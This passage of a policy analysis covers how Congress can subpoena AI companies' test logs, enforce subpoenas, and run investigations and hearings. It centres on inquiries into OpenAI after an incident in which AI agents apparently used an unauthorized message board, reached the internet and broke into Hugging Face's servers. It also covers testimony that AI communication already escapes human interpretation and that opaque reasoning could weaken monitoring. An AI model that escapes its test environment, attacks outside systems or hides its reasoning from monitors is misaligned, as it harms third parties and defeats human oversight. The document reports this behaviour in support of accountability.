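A chair who wants AI test logs can avoid the problem in Watkins by stating the subject of the investigation in the letter that accompanies the subpoena and explaining why the logs matter to it. An insider who has seen the tests can help by telling staff which logs record an agent's actions and which record only its scores.

### Why a company cannot borrow the president's protection

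*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) set a stricter test for subpoenas that seek a president's personal papers. House committees had subpoenaed Donald Trump's accounting firm and banks for his financial records. The Supreme Court told judges in such cases to consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than reasonably necessary, how strong Congress's evidence of a legislative purpose was, and how much the subpoena would burden the president.

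The Court asked these questions in *Mazars* because Congress and the president are rival branches of government, and one might use subpoenas to weaken the other. It faulted the lower courts for relying on cases that did not involve a president's papers, but it did not overrule those cases. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the *Mazars* questions appear tailored to presidential records. A subpoena to an AI company would almost certainly have to pass only the easier test, although OpenAI would like a judge to ask all of the *Mazars* questions about its logs.

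*Mazars* is more useful to companies as an example of who can sue. Trump could challenge those subpoenas before anyone enforced them because they went to his accountants and bankers, who had no reason of their own to refuse. Suppose a committee subpoenaed METR, the outside evaluator, for records OpenAI had shared with it. OpenAI could ask a court to stop METR from complying, provided it did not sue the members of Congress. It could not bring a similar suit over a subpoena to OpenAI itself. A committee that wants to avoid early litigation should therefore usually subpoena the company directly.

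### Objections an AI company might raise

Trade secrets are the most obvious objection, since test logs may show how a company builds and prompts its models. Companies have no general right to keep trade secrets from Congress. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), Ashland Oil tried to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee confidential data about the company's gas reserves. The D.C. Circuit refused to block the disclosure and presumed that the committee would handle the data responsibly.

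That precedent could matter in 2027, because the commission's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic may produce some of the records Congress wants. Federal law allows the commission to share them with congressional committees if it notifies the company. A House chair could also subpoena the commission's copies, although an agency under Trump's control might resist.

OpenAI would still have reason to worry about publication, because members who read a trade secret aloud at a hearing are immune from lawsuits. The company therefore has to negotiate protections beforehand. It might offer to remove passages about model design, or to let committee staff read the logs at its office without taking copies. A chair would lose little by agreeing, because the inquiry is about what the agents did and when people noticed.

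A nondisclosure agreement is a much weaker objection, because courts generally will not enforce a private contract to stop someone from obeying a valid subpoena. A subpoena can therefore help even a witness who wants to talk. A former Anthropic employee who voluntarily gives documents to a committee may face a claim for breach of contract, but if the committee subpoenas them, the employee can answer that the law required it. Congressional staff call this a "friendly" subpoena. It covers what the witness gives the committee, but not a book or a television interview on the same subject.

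Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, could keep more information from Congress. Both chambers have long maintained that privileges created by judges do not bind them. King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* (2026) cites a July 2026 letter in which the House science committee told the National Academies that such privileges do not automatically limit the committee's access to information. In practice, committees usually respect the privilege or get what they need another way. No federal appeals court has definitively ruled on whether the privilege binds Congress.

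Recent decisions have helped companies a little. The Supreme Court wrote in *Mazars* that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep privileges such as this one. The D.C. Circuit repeated the point in July 2026 when it upheld the contempt conviction of Peter Navarro, a Trump adviser. Neither court had to decide the question, so their remarks are not binding. A New York federal judge has read the *Mazars* remark to mean only that a witness may raise the privilege and the committee may then overrule it.

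OpenAI could plausibly use the privilege to withhold some of its file on the dismissal of its three safety researchers, which probably contains a good deal of legal advice. Engineers created the test logs in the course of ordinary work, and sending a copy to a lawyer would not make them privileged. The company would have to list the documents it withheld and give reasons, because it may lose the privilege if its claim is late or vague.

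The First Amendment applies to congressional investigations, but *Barenblatt* requires courts to weigh a witness's rights against the government's need for the information. OpenAI might have a respectable argument for withholding its lobbying strategy or its employees' political donations, but it would have a poor one for withholding records of what a piece of software did to Hugging Face's servers.

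Corporations have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court established this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) it held that the person who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate that person. OpenAI would have to hand over a subpoenaed email even if it suggested an executive had committed a crime.

The executive could still refuse to answer questions about the email, but would have to appear and do so in person. A committee can overcome that refusal by granting immunity, which requires a two-thirds vote of its members and a court order. Prosecutors then cannot use the testimony or anything they learn from it. Congress gave Oliver North immunity during its investigation of secret arms sales to Iran, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced witnesses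 at his trial. A chair who suspects that an AI executive broke the law should carefully consider the risk to a prosecution before seeking immunity.

A company that considers a subpoena too broad has a better case for negotiating its scope than for refusing to comply. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld a contempt conviction for defying a subpoena that sought essentially all of an organization's records on certain subjects. Given that ruling, a judge would be unlikely to reject a request for three months of test logs as too broad. The logs could still be enormous, given how many agents took part in the Hugging Face incident alone, so OpenAI could reasonably propose to start with those from runs that its security systems had flagged.

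Of a company's objections, security deserves the most sympathy. Logs of a successful attack may contain working exploits, and congressional networks are an attractive target. In November 2025 the Congressional Budget Office confirmed that an intruder had breached its systems. But committees already handle classified documents, and both chambers' rules allow closed hearings to protect national security. The risk justifies using a secure reading room, delaying disclosure until the flaw is patched, or removing exploit code, but it does not entitle the company to withhold the logs entirely.

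A newer objection is executive privilege, which protects the president's confidential deliberations. A Justice Department legal opinion may extend it to some communications with private companies, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Memo on Executive Privilege* (2026). An AI company that had discussed a security incident with Trump's advisers might therefore tell Congress that it cannot reveal the conversation. But Judge Millett (2026) explained in *United States v. Navarro* that only the president or an authorized representative can claim the privilege, and that it covers material that the president or close White House advisers asked for and received. The privilege would therefore not cover OpenAI's routine test logs.

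Navarro argued that he had honestly believed executive privilege excused him, but the court held that his belief was no defense. The same court had held in *Licavoli v. United States* (1961) that a lawyer's mistaken advice is no defense either. An executive who deliberately withholds logs because the company's lawyers think the subpoena is invalid therefore risks conviction if a court disagrees.

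### Arrest by Congress

Congress has three ways to enforce a subpoena, and the oldest is to arrest the person who defied it. Under its power of inherent contempt, the House or Senate can vote to have its sergeant at arms detain the person, hold a trial in the chamber or before a committee, and keep the person in custody until they comply or that Congress ends.

Neither chamber has successfully used its own power to jail someone for contempt since the 1930s. In 1934 the Senate was investigating airmail contracts when William MacCracken, a Washington lawyer, let clients remove papers that a committee had subpoenaed. The Senate sentenced him to ten days in jail, and the Supreme Court upheld its power to do so in *Jurney v. MacCracken* (1935). That precedent would count against an AI executive whose staff deleted logs after a subpoena arrived, because it allows Congress to punish past obstruction.

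Inherent contempt is in theory the fastest method, because the chamber can start without a prosecutor or judge. It would still have to use floor time for a trial and decide where to hold the prisoner, who could ask a court for release. Because a company cannot be jailed, the chamber would have to detain an executive who controlled the records. Some members have suggested fines instead. In July 2024 the House narrowly rejected a resolution that would have fined Attorney General Merrick Garland $10,000 a day.

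### Criminal prosecution

In 1857 Congress made it a crime to defy its subpoenas. Under 2 U.S.C. 192, anyone who willfully fails to appear or to produce subpoenaed papers, or who refuses to answer a pertinent question, commits a misdemeanor. The maximum penalty is a year in jail and a $100,000 fine for a person, or a $200,000 fine for a company, which is a negligible amount for OpenAI. A conviction also does not force anyone to hand over the documents, so the statute works mainly as a threat against individual executives.

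Under Section 194, the committee reports the refusal, the full House or Senate votes, and its presiding officer sends the case to a federal prosecutor. The law describes presenting the case to a grand jury as the prosecutor's "duty", but the Justice Department has long claimed the right to decline.

Navarro's case moved fairly quickly by these standards, but the House committee that subpoenaed him never got his testimony. The committee, which was investigating the attack on the Capitol, issued the subpoena in February 2022. The House voted to hold him in contempt that April, and a grand jury indicted him in June. A jury convicted him in September 2023. He finished a four-month sentence in July 2024, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the conviction two years later. The court has since refused to rehear the case, so Navarro can now appeal only to the Supreme Court, according to the Washington Examiner's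 *Appeals court denies Peter Navarro bid to rehear contempt challenge*.

The outcome depends heavily on who runs the Justice Department. A jury also convicted Steve Bannon, another Trump adviser, of defying that committee, and he served a four-month sentence. Trump's Justice Department later asked to drop the case for good, and in April 2026 the Supreme Court sent it back to a lower court to consider that request (Roll Call, *Supreme Court returns Bannon contempt of Congress case to lower court*, 2026).

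The case of Ralph de la Torre is a closer guide for an AI company, because he ran a private business and had no claim to executive privilege. On 25 July 2024, the Senate health committee subpoenaed de la Torre, the chief executive of Steward Health Care, to testify about the company's collapse. He asked for a postponement, accused the senators of having decided that he was guilty, and did not appear at the hearing on 12 September. A week later the committee approved criminal and civil contempt resolutions. On 25 September the full Senate unanimously approved the criminal resolution, in its first criminal contempt vote since 1971.

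De la Torre sued the committee and 20 of its members five days later. He argued that by calling a witness who had already invoked the Fifth Amendment, they could gain only the chance to humiliate him on television. A district judge dismissed the suit in September 2025, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed on 31 July 2026. Millett wrote that he was "completely wrong" because the privilege lets witnesses decline particular questions but does not excuse them from appearing. The court would not consider the senators' motives. Arnold & Porter's *D.C. Circuit Reaffirms That Congressional Witnesses Must Appear to Invoke the Fifth Amendment* (2026) advises companies to engage carefully with Congress from the start, since courts are unlikely to intervene.

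De la Torre lost in court, but the Senate had not obtained his testimony. Nearly two years after the contempt vote, the judges were still writing about what he could argue "should a contempt prosecution move forward". The Congressional Research Service reports that the Senate also approved a civil suit against him, but the court's account mentions a full Senate vote only on the criminal resolution. He resigned as Steward's chief executive soon after the contempt vote and blamed the senators for his resignation.

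Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a contempt charge, so they have until September 2029 to charge him. A new president will take office that January. An AI executive who defied a subpoena in 2027 could likewise avoid charges under Trump's Justice Department and then face them under the next president's.

The threat of contempt can still persuade a witness to testify. In January 2026 the House Oversight committee voted to recommend contempt charges against Bill and Hillary Clinton, who had refused to give depositions about Jeffrey Epstein. Both agreed to testify in early February, before the full House had voted. Neither holds office now, so their case suggests that the threat can work on private citizens, particularly when the other party controls the Justice Department. An executive on good terms with the administration would have less reason to fear prosecution.

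### Civil lawsuits

Congress can also ask a federal court to order compliance. This is usually the best choice if a committee wants the documents, because a judge can fine the company every day until it produces them, or jail an executive who ignores the order. The suit does not need the Justice Department's approval.

A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1365, gives the Senate a clear way to enforce subpoenas against private parties by suing in the federal trial court in Washington. The full Senate must first pass a resolution, and then its own lawyers file the suit. Democrats will have the votes to pass the resolution in 2027, although they may need some Republican support if opponents filibuster it.

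The best example for an AI company is the Senate's suit against Carl Ferrer, chief executive of the classified-ad website Backpage.com. PSI was investigating the site over sex trafficking and subpoenaed Ferrer for documents on 1 October 2015. He handed over little and objected that the subpoena was too broad, sought irrelevant material and violated the First Amendment by intruding on the site's editorial decisions. The Senate voted 96–0 on 17 March 2016 to take him to court.

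On 5 August a federal judge rejected Ferrer's objections and gave him ten days to comply. He appealed, but the Supreme Court refused on 13 September to put the order on hold, and he then handed over the documents. Ferrer had also failed to claim attorney-client privilege on time. PSI argued that he had waived it, and the judge ordered him to produce the material he said was privileged too. In May 2017 the D.C. Circuit dismissed what remained of his appeal because PSI had finished its investigation, so the court did not decide whether Congress has to respect the privilege.

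The Senate therefore needed almost a year to get what it had asked for, even with unanimous support and an unpopular defendant. An AI company could afford better lawyers and might find more sympathetic senators. But its objections would be much like Ferrer's, and a judge could consult that ruling, although it would not be binding.

The House has no equivalent statute. Either the full House or a group of its leaders must authorize the suit. The group consists of the Speaker and the majority and minority leaders and whips, so Democrats will hold three of its five votes from January.

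A company could then argue that the House has no right to sue. A D.C. Circuit panel accepted that argument by two votes to one in August 2020, when the House was trying to compel Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, to testify. The full court set the decision aside and agreed to rehear the case, but the two sides settled in 2021, and McGahn gave a private interview two years after the subpoena. The question remains open, but lower courts have let House committees sue in other cases, so the House would probably win against an AI company. The company could still delay that outcome for a long time.

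### A subpoena for test logs in autumn 2026

Time matters most near the end of a Congress. Suppose the Republican chair of House Homeland Security had decided in October 2026 to subpoena the OpenAI logs that Greg Casar had requested without success, and that everyone in Congress then moved quickly. The committee's cybersecurity subcommittee had already asked for a briefing, but under the committee's rules only the full committee's chair could issue the subpoena.

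| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2026 | The chair consults the ranking member. |
| 19 October | The chair subpoenas logs of all agent tests that OpenAI ran from May to July. |
| 2 November | OpenAI sends summaries by the deadline but withholds the logs, citing trade secrets and security. |
| 16 November | The chair rejects both objections and offers to let staff read the logs at OpenAI's office. OpenAI declines. |
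| 2 December | The committee votes to recommend contempt. |
| 10 December | The full House refers OpenAI for prosecution and authorizes a civil suit. |
| 3 January 2027 | The House's term ends. |

The House votes 52 days after the subpoena, ten days faster than the Senate did with de la Torre, but only 24 days remain for the lawsuit. The judge in the Backpage case took more than four months to rule.

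The subpoena expires on 3 January. In *Committee on the Judiciary v. Miers* (2008), another dispute over White House testimony, the D.C. Circuit explained that each House of Representatives ceases to exist as a legal body when its term ends, and its subpoenas expire with it. The lawsuit would lose its basis unless the new House chose to continue it, as the House did in 2009 with the *Miers* case. The chair's authority and the House resolution that lets most committees take depositions would also end.

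The criminal referral would survive the end of the House that made it. OpenAI would have committed any offense on 2 November, when it failed to produce the logs, so a prosecutor could still bring charges. Navarro's trial took place eight months after the end of the House that had cited him. But if the committee had recommended contempt and the full House had not voted in December before its term ended, prosecutors would have no referral to act on, and the new House would have to start again.

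OpenAI would also remain liable for destroying evidence. An executive who ordered staff in December to delete the logs to keep them from the committee could still be prosecuted for obstruction after the subpoena expired. The House would keep anything OpenAI had already handed over, and the new committee could use it.

A Senate subpoena issued on the same day would be more likely to survive the end of the Congress. Only a third of senators face election at a time, so the Senate treats itself as a continuing body, and the Supreme Court relied on this in *McGrain* when it held that the end of a Congress had not made that dispute moot. The Democrat who takes over the committee would still have to decide whether to press the demand.

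If the subpoena came from the House, the new chair could issue a new one with the same list of documents once the committee had organized and adopted its rules. That may take a few weeks; in 2025 PSI did not adopt its rules until 20 February. By refusing in the autumn, OpenAI would have gained perhaps two or three months. The next subpoena would come from a Democratic chair with nearly two years left to enforce it.

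## Committee investigations and the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations

A congressional investigation is a sustained effort by staff to establish facts from documents and witnesses, usually ending in a written report. It often begins with a letter and includes a hearing, so people easily confuse the three. But an aide can draft a letter in an afternoon, and a hearing gives each member only a few minutes with each witness. Investigators spend months reading records, including any logs the committee obtains by subpoena, and comparing what people tell them with what the company wrote down at the time.

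### What PSI is

The Senate's best-known investigators work for the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (PSI), part of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The Senate created PSI in January 1948 to continue the work of Harry Truman's wartime committee on the national defense program. PSI hires its own staff, issues its own subpoenas and chooses its own subjects, according to its *Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations Historical Background*.

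At first PSI mostly investigated waste and corruption in government. Its jurisdiction now also covers crimes that affect the nation's health, welfare or safety, including computer fraud. The Hugging Face break-in falls easily within that jurisdiction. Whether AI companies are building something that could kill everyone fits it less well, although a chair could cite PSI's authority over national security methods and federal regulatory programs.

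Joseph McCarthy chaired PSI in 1953 and 1954 and used it to accuse people of communism on flimsy evidence. The Senate censured him in December 1954. The next year PSI adopted rules that gave witnesses more protection, and it strengthened both parties' rights to hire staff, start investigations and see all of PSI's information. As a result, the minority party can do more on PSI than on most committees.

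PSI adopts new rules every two years. The table shows how the 2023 rules, published in the Congressional Record as *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations Rules of Procedure* (2023), divided the work.

| Step | Chair and majority staff | Ranking member and minority staff |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary inquiry | Can start one after notifying the minority | Can start one after notifying the majority |
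| Full investigation | Need the ranking member's approval | Need the chair's approval |
| Subpoena or deposition notice | The chair can issue either | Cannot issue either |
| Public hearing | Need the ranking member's approval or a majority vote | Need the chair's approval or a majority vote |
| Reporting a suspected crime to the authorities | Need the ranking member's agreement or a majority vote | Need the chair's agreement or a majority vote |

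If PSI keeps these rules in 2027, a Democratic chair will need the Republican ranking member's approval for a full investigation of OpenAI. But the chair could open a preliminary inquiry alone, and the subpoena rule requires only notice to the ranking member and a short wait.

The minority also gets at least a third of the money for staff salaries, which pays for a good deal of independent work. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who is PSI's ranking member, has been investigating how data centers affect the places where companies build them. He has asked state utility regulators for information, according to Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly*. PSI's online library lists a July 2026 minority staff memo on the price collapse of President Trump's cryptocurrency and a disclosure by a Postal Service whistleblower.

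An inquiry started by a senator in the minority can grow if that senator's party takes control of the Senate. Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, began investigating money laundering as PSI's ranking member and got hearings on it in 1999. He became chair in June 2001 and continued the work, which contributed to the money-laundering rules in the Patriot Act that October. Blumenthal, who chaired PSI until January 2025, could likewise pursue his unanswered questions to OpenAI if he becomes chair again.

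Another rule lets the leaders of the minority staff see everything in PSI's files, so a person who gives documents to the chair's investigators cannot count on keeping them from the other party. Before handing anything over, an insider who trusts only one senator should ask that senator's staff whether the material will go into the subcommittee's files.

### From a tip to a report

PSI inquiries often start with a tip or a news story. Staff interview the source, work out which claims they could prove, and write to the company for documents. They then interview employees, beginning with people who can explain the documents and leaving senior executives until later, when staff have more to ask them.

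Early interviews are usually voluntary, but PSI can subpoena a witness who refuses. In July 2026 PSI's Republican chair, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, requested an interview with Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious-disease chief. Johnson (2026) wrote that he would "not hesitate to use compulsory process" if Fauci refused or delayed. PSI can also send a witness a deposition notice, but under its 2023 rules it could begin contempt proceedings against someone who failed to appear only if a subpoena came with the notice.

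Next, staff draft their findings and check each one against the evidence. A formal subcommittee report needs a majority vote, and members ordinarily get at least ten days to comment on it first. Majority or minority staff can also publish a report or memo under their own name. The hearing often comes last, so that senators can question executives about documents the public has just seen.

PSI's investigation of the energy company Enron shows how much work this can take. After Enron collapsed in late 2001, staff reviewed more than two million pages of documents and conducted over 100 interviews. PSI held four hearings and issued three bipartisan reports, and its findings contributed to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate accounting law that Congress passed in July 2002. Enron was bankrupt by then, however, and a solvent company like OpenAI can pay lawyers to contest every request.

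### Backpage

In April 2015 PSI began investigating Backpage, where pimps advertised children for sex. The company said it screened ads carefully and helped the police, and PSI staff wanted to know what its screeners actually did.

Backpage resisted the subpoena until the Senate won in court in 2016. The investigation produced more than a million pages of documents, according to Rob Portman, the Ohio Republican who then chaired PSI. In January 2017, PSI's staff published a report showing that Backpage's software had deleted words such as "teenage" and "lolita" from ads before publishing them, so the screening the company had boasted about was hiding evidence of crimes. Former moderators helped staff understand the records, and one said that everyone doing the job knew the adult ads were for prostitution.

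Backpage closed its American adult section within hours of the report. Its executives appeared at a PSI hearing the next day and invoked the Fifth Amendment. In April 2018 federal agents seized the website, its chief executive pleaded guilty, and Trump signed a law that made it easier to sue or prosecute websites that facilitate sex trafficking. Prosecutors had their own investigation, so the guilty plea was not due to PSI alone. The report's influence on the law is clearer, because senators cited it repeatedly when they argued that existing law protected Backpage too well.

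PSI could investigate an AI developer the same way when the company has made a public claim about safety. Suppose an insider told PSI that managers had removed the worst test results from a model's published safety report. Staff could request the drafts, the comments on them and the messages in which someone decided on the final version. They could see that a damaging result had disappeared between two drafts without understanding how the model worked.

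But the report came 21 months after the investigation began, and an AI company might release several new models in that time.

### Medicare Advantage insurers

PSI's most relevant precedent concerns companies that used automation rather than built it. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide government-funded health coverage, mainly to people over 65. In 2023 the news outlet STAT reported that insurers were using an algorithm to decide when to stop paying for patients' care. On 17 May 2023 PSI, then chaired by Blumenthal, held a hearing on the subject and asked the three largest insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, for documents.

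The majority staff published their report, *Refusal of Recovery*, on 17 October 2024, after obtaining more than 280,000 pages from the companies. It concerned post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after an operation. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9 percent of requests for this care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022, a period when it was automating parts of its review process. Its staff once discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. CVS expected to save more than $77 million over three years from a project that used AI to reduce spending on nursing facilities.

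These figures are troubling, but they do not show that software caused the extra refusals. Insurers also changed their policies and contractors in those years, and the pandemic disrupted hospital care. UnitedHealthcare said the report mischaracterized its practices. To separate these causes, investigators would have needed to run the same requests through the system with and without the automated steps, or at least examine a large sample of individual decisions. The report relied instead on the companies' statistics and internal documents.

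The report had modest consequences. The staff recommended that Medicare's administrators collect refusal rates for each type of care, audit insurers whose rates rose sharply, and keep predictive software from having too much influence over human reviewers. In November 2024 the administrators proposed new limits on insurers' use of AI, which they must have been drafting before the report came out. The Trump administration left those limits out of the final rule in April 2025.

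PSI would run into the same difficulty with an AI developer. Documents can show that executives knew about a problem, how much money was at stake and what they decided, but they are much less useful for working out why a model behaved as it did. An investigation of the two OpenAI employees' warnings would suit PSI well, since it would concern who read the emails and what they did next. Staff would struggle to determine whether better monitoring would have stopped the agents, unless they brought in people who could test it.

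### Hawley's investigation of OpenAI

Josh Hawley is a member of PSI, according to LegiList's *Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, but he opened his OpenAI investigation as chair of another subcommittee of the same committee, the one on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. He announced it in a letter to Sam Altman dated 9 September 2026.

Hawley drew most of his grounds from OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face incident. He called it "reckless" to continue testing after the company had detected rogue behavior, and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. He also objected that the outside investigators had seen too little of what happened before and after the attack.

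Hawley also cited warnings that Jacob Coxon and other Anthropic researchers had posted that week, Curi reported, including three researchers' estimates that AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. He then asked what would happen if agents hacked banks, utilities or other critical infrastructure. That concern helps explain why a disaster subcommittee might take an interest. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) quoted another of his questions: "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

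Coxon's posts contained no document for Congress to follow up, but within days they helped persuade a Republican chair to ask another company for its records. They also made the investigation's scope very wide. Staff can find out who allowed OpenAI's tests to resume, and they might learn what its executives privately believe about the chance of human extinction, but they cannot determine from the company's files whether that chance is above 10 percent.

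Hawley asked OpenAI 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October. He wanted internal communications, technical information and the company's policies on rogue AI activity. By early December, OpenAI's only known response was to point to its published report. It may have sent him documents privately, as companies often do, but he had not announced receiving any.

Three months after it began in September 2026, the PSI inquiry was still at the document-request stage, and no interviews, depositions or draft findings were public. It would produce its report in February 2028 if it took as long as the Medicare Advantage inquiry, or in June 2028 if it took as long as the Backpage investigation. Hawley will lose his chairmanship before either date, in January 2027.

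He also has less power to issue subpoenas than PSI's chair, because his ranking member can force a vote on one. He could ask Rand Paul, who chairs the full committee until January, to issue it. By contrast, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had announced on 24 August that he was subpoenaing OpenAI over the same break-in (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* identified the questions that now seem most worth asking. An internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI later rebuilt the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 8 July. Who authorized that, and had anyone told them about the agent? A small staff could probably answer both questions from a few calendar entries, emails and interviews,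 without first understanding every log.

An investigation may be most likely to be completed if Hawley and Blumenthal combine their work at PSI. They asked OpenAI overlapping questions on the same day, and had written joint letters to UnitedHealthcare and CVS that July. If Blumenthal became chair and Hawley ranking member, the two could approve a full investigation by themselves. But Hawley could easily lose interest or prefer another committee. He has opened inquiries into several technology companies, including one into Meta's chatbots in 2025.

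### What insiders can add, and what staff still lack

An insider can save investigators months by telling them where to look. OpenAI used the name IM1 in its public report for the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack, but its engineers may well have used another name in their messages. A request for "all communications about IM1" could then return very little, and the company's lawyers could truthfully say they had searched for the term. Someone who worked on the tests could supply the names engineers actually used and the channels where they discussed problems.

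Technical terms cause similar trouble. In the letter that Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released, he asked whether OpenAI had studied how "opaque recurrence" in its GPT-6 Astra model would affect oversight. The term refers to repeated internal processing that leaves no readable text. Much of the monitoring of AI agents depends on reading their written reasoning, so opaque recurrence could make a future break-in harder to reconstruct. Few Senate aides would have known to ask about this, but the letter drew partly on a public post by Tomek Korbak, who was then still a safety researcher at OpenAI.

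Insiders can also spot incomplete answers. If OpenAI told PSI that its security team had reviewed every alert, a former member of that team might know that a different team handled alerts from research computers. If the company produced only the final version of a risk assessment, someone who had commented on the draft would know that an earlier version existed. Staff could then request the missing record without revealing their source, provided enough other people knew about the record.

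An insider may still be wrong about some things. An engineer may have seen one team's warnings but not the executives' reply, and someone who left in June has no firsthand knowledge of what happened in July. Dismissed employees may also have a grievance. PSI staff should check each claim in an insider's account, looking for documents that would disprove it as well as ones that support it.

Even excellent sources cannot give Congress access to the company's systems. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the agents' message board alone. Staff would probably need an AI model to sort through that many, and they should not use one of OpenAI's. They also couldn't repeat the tests to see whether the agents would behave the same way, because the company owns the model and the computers that run it.

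PSI can hire consultants or borrow specialists from federal agencies, but the agencies may not have enough information either. ABC News reported that on the day Hawley's investigation became public, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, urged OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies what they needed to assess its models. Outside evaluators such as METR know more about these systems than almost anyone in government. But they depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models, and some might hesitate to help a hostile investigation of a company they want to work with again.

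As a practical compromise, PSI could choose its own experts to design tests and watch OpenAI run them. OpenAI could make a good argument that a subpoena covers existing records and testimony but not new experiments, so PSI would need to negotiate the tests.

### The proposed select committee

Some members of Congress want a new committee that could build up this expertise. Coxon's resignation prompted Senator Ruben Gallego to propose one in September, a proposal that worried some existing committees. Gallego asked for a Senate select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress, with subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation. Its membership and leadership would both be bipartisan, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*.

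On 29 September, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, also called for a bipartisan Senate select committee, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. House Democrats were preparing a select committee with subpoena power in case they won the chamber, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*, which cited Politico.

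The election made these plans more realistic. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Schumer and Van Hollen, urging them to consider a select committee that would "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). The next day, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to quickly put guardrails around AI.

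The most ambitious version would be a joint committee of both chambers. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued for one in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI* because it considers automated AI research an urgent danger. On 7 December Slotkin (2026), a Democratic senator from Michigan, proposed an apparently permanent "Joint Committee on AI" with power to pass laws and oversee the industry, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in the 1940s. No committee can pass a law by itself, but the atomic energy committee could send bills to both chambers. It is a mixed precedent, because critics came to see it as too favorable to the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

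All of these remained proposals in early December. The House could create a select committee by majority vote, perhaps as part of the rules it adopts on 3 January. The Senate would need to pass a resolution, which opponents could filibuster, so Democrats would probably need at least four Republican votes. The resolution's details would matter a great deal to insiders. If the bipartisan leadership Gallego proposed required both leaders to approve every subpoena, the new committee could find it harder than PSI to compel a company to produce documents.

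PSI also has experienced investigators and could begin within weeks of the new Congress organizing, while a select committee would first have to find members, staff and offices. Delaying an OpenAI inquiry until a new committee is ready therefore seems a mistake. The Senate has combined the two before. In 1957, after PSI had uncovered evidence of labor racketeering, the Senate created a select committee on the subject, took half its members from PSI and let the two panels share staff and offices. When the select committee expired in 1960, PSI took over its jurisdiction and files.

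## Hearings and publication of evidence

A hearing is a committee meeting where members question witnesses, usually in public and on camera. Investigators can usually learn more in private. House lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December 2026, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

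A witness at a hearing has to answer at once or avoid the question in public, and members can follow up, whereas a company's lawyers can spend weeks on a letter and leave the awkward question unanswered. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing group Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, meaning it had already happened. When asked how anyone could monitor such systems, he said researchers had no reliable technical solution. This exchange, reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), would have taken two rounds of letters.

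### Invitations, oaths and immunity

Most witnesses testify because a committee invited them. Committees must normally announce a hearing at least a week ahead, and they ask witnesses to submit a written statement beforehand. An invitation creates no legal duty to attend. If the witness declines, the chair can announce the refusal, invite someone else or seek a subpoena.

Any member can administer an oath to a witness before their committee, although not every committee does so routinely. The transcript in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* shows the chair citing a committee rule when asking witnesses at the June 2026 hearing to raise their right hands. A witness commits perjury by willfully stating something material under oath that they do not believe, and the maximum sentence is five years. Lying to a committee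 investigation without an oath can bring the same sentence under the false-statements law, so the oath adds less legal risk than it might seem to.

Prosecutors have often struggled to win convictions for perjury before Congress. In *Christoffel v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court overturned a union official's conviction because the trial court had not required the jury to find that enough committee members were in the room when he gave his false answer. House committees now need only two members present to take testimony, and many Senate committees need only one.

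Vague questions cause more trouble today. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but did not mention his own. The Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads, and that the questioner should have followed up. If a senator asked an OpenAI executive whether anyone had warned the company about weak monitoring, the executive could reply that OpenAI takes every warning seriously. A senator who had seen the two employees' emails would know to ask again.

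Witnesses are even harder to prosecute for stating opinions. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, and the Justice Department never charged them with perjury. An AI executive who testifies that a model is safe enough to release would be similarly hard to convict, so a committee would do better to ask which tests the model failed.

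A committee can close a hearing by a public vote. Senate rules allow closed hearings to protect national security and certain trade secrets, among other things. The House's general rule covers national security, sensitive law enforcement information and matters protected by a law or House rule, but does not mention trade secrets. An insider may prefer a closed session because it keeps the testimony off television, but members of both parties can still attend, and the committee may later vote to publish the transcript.

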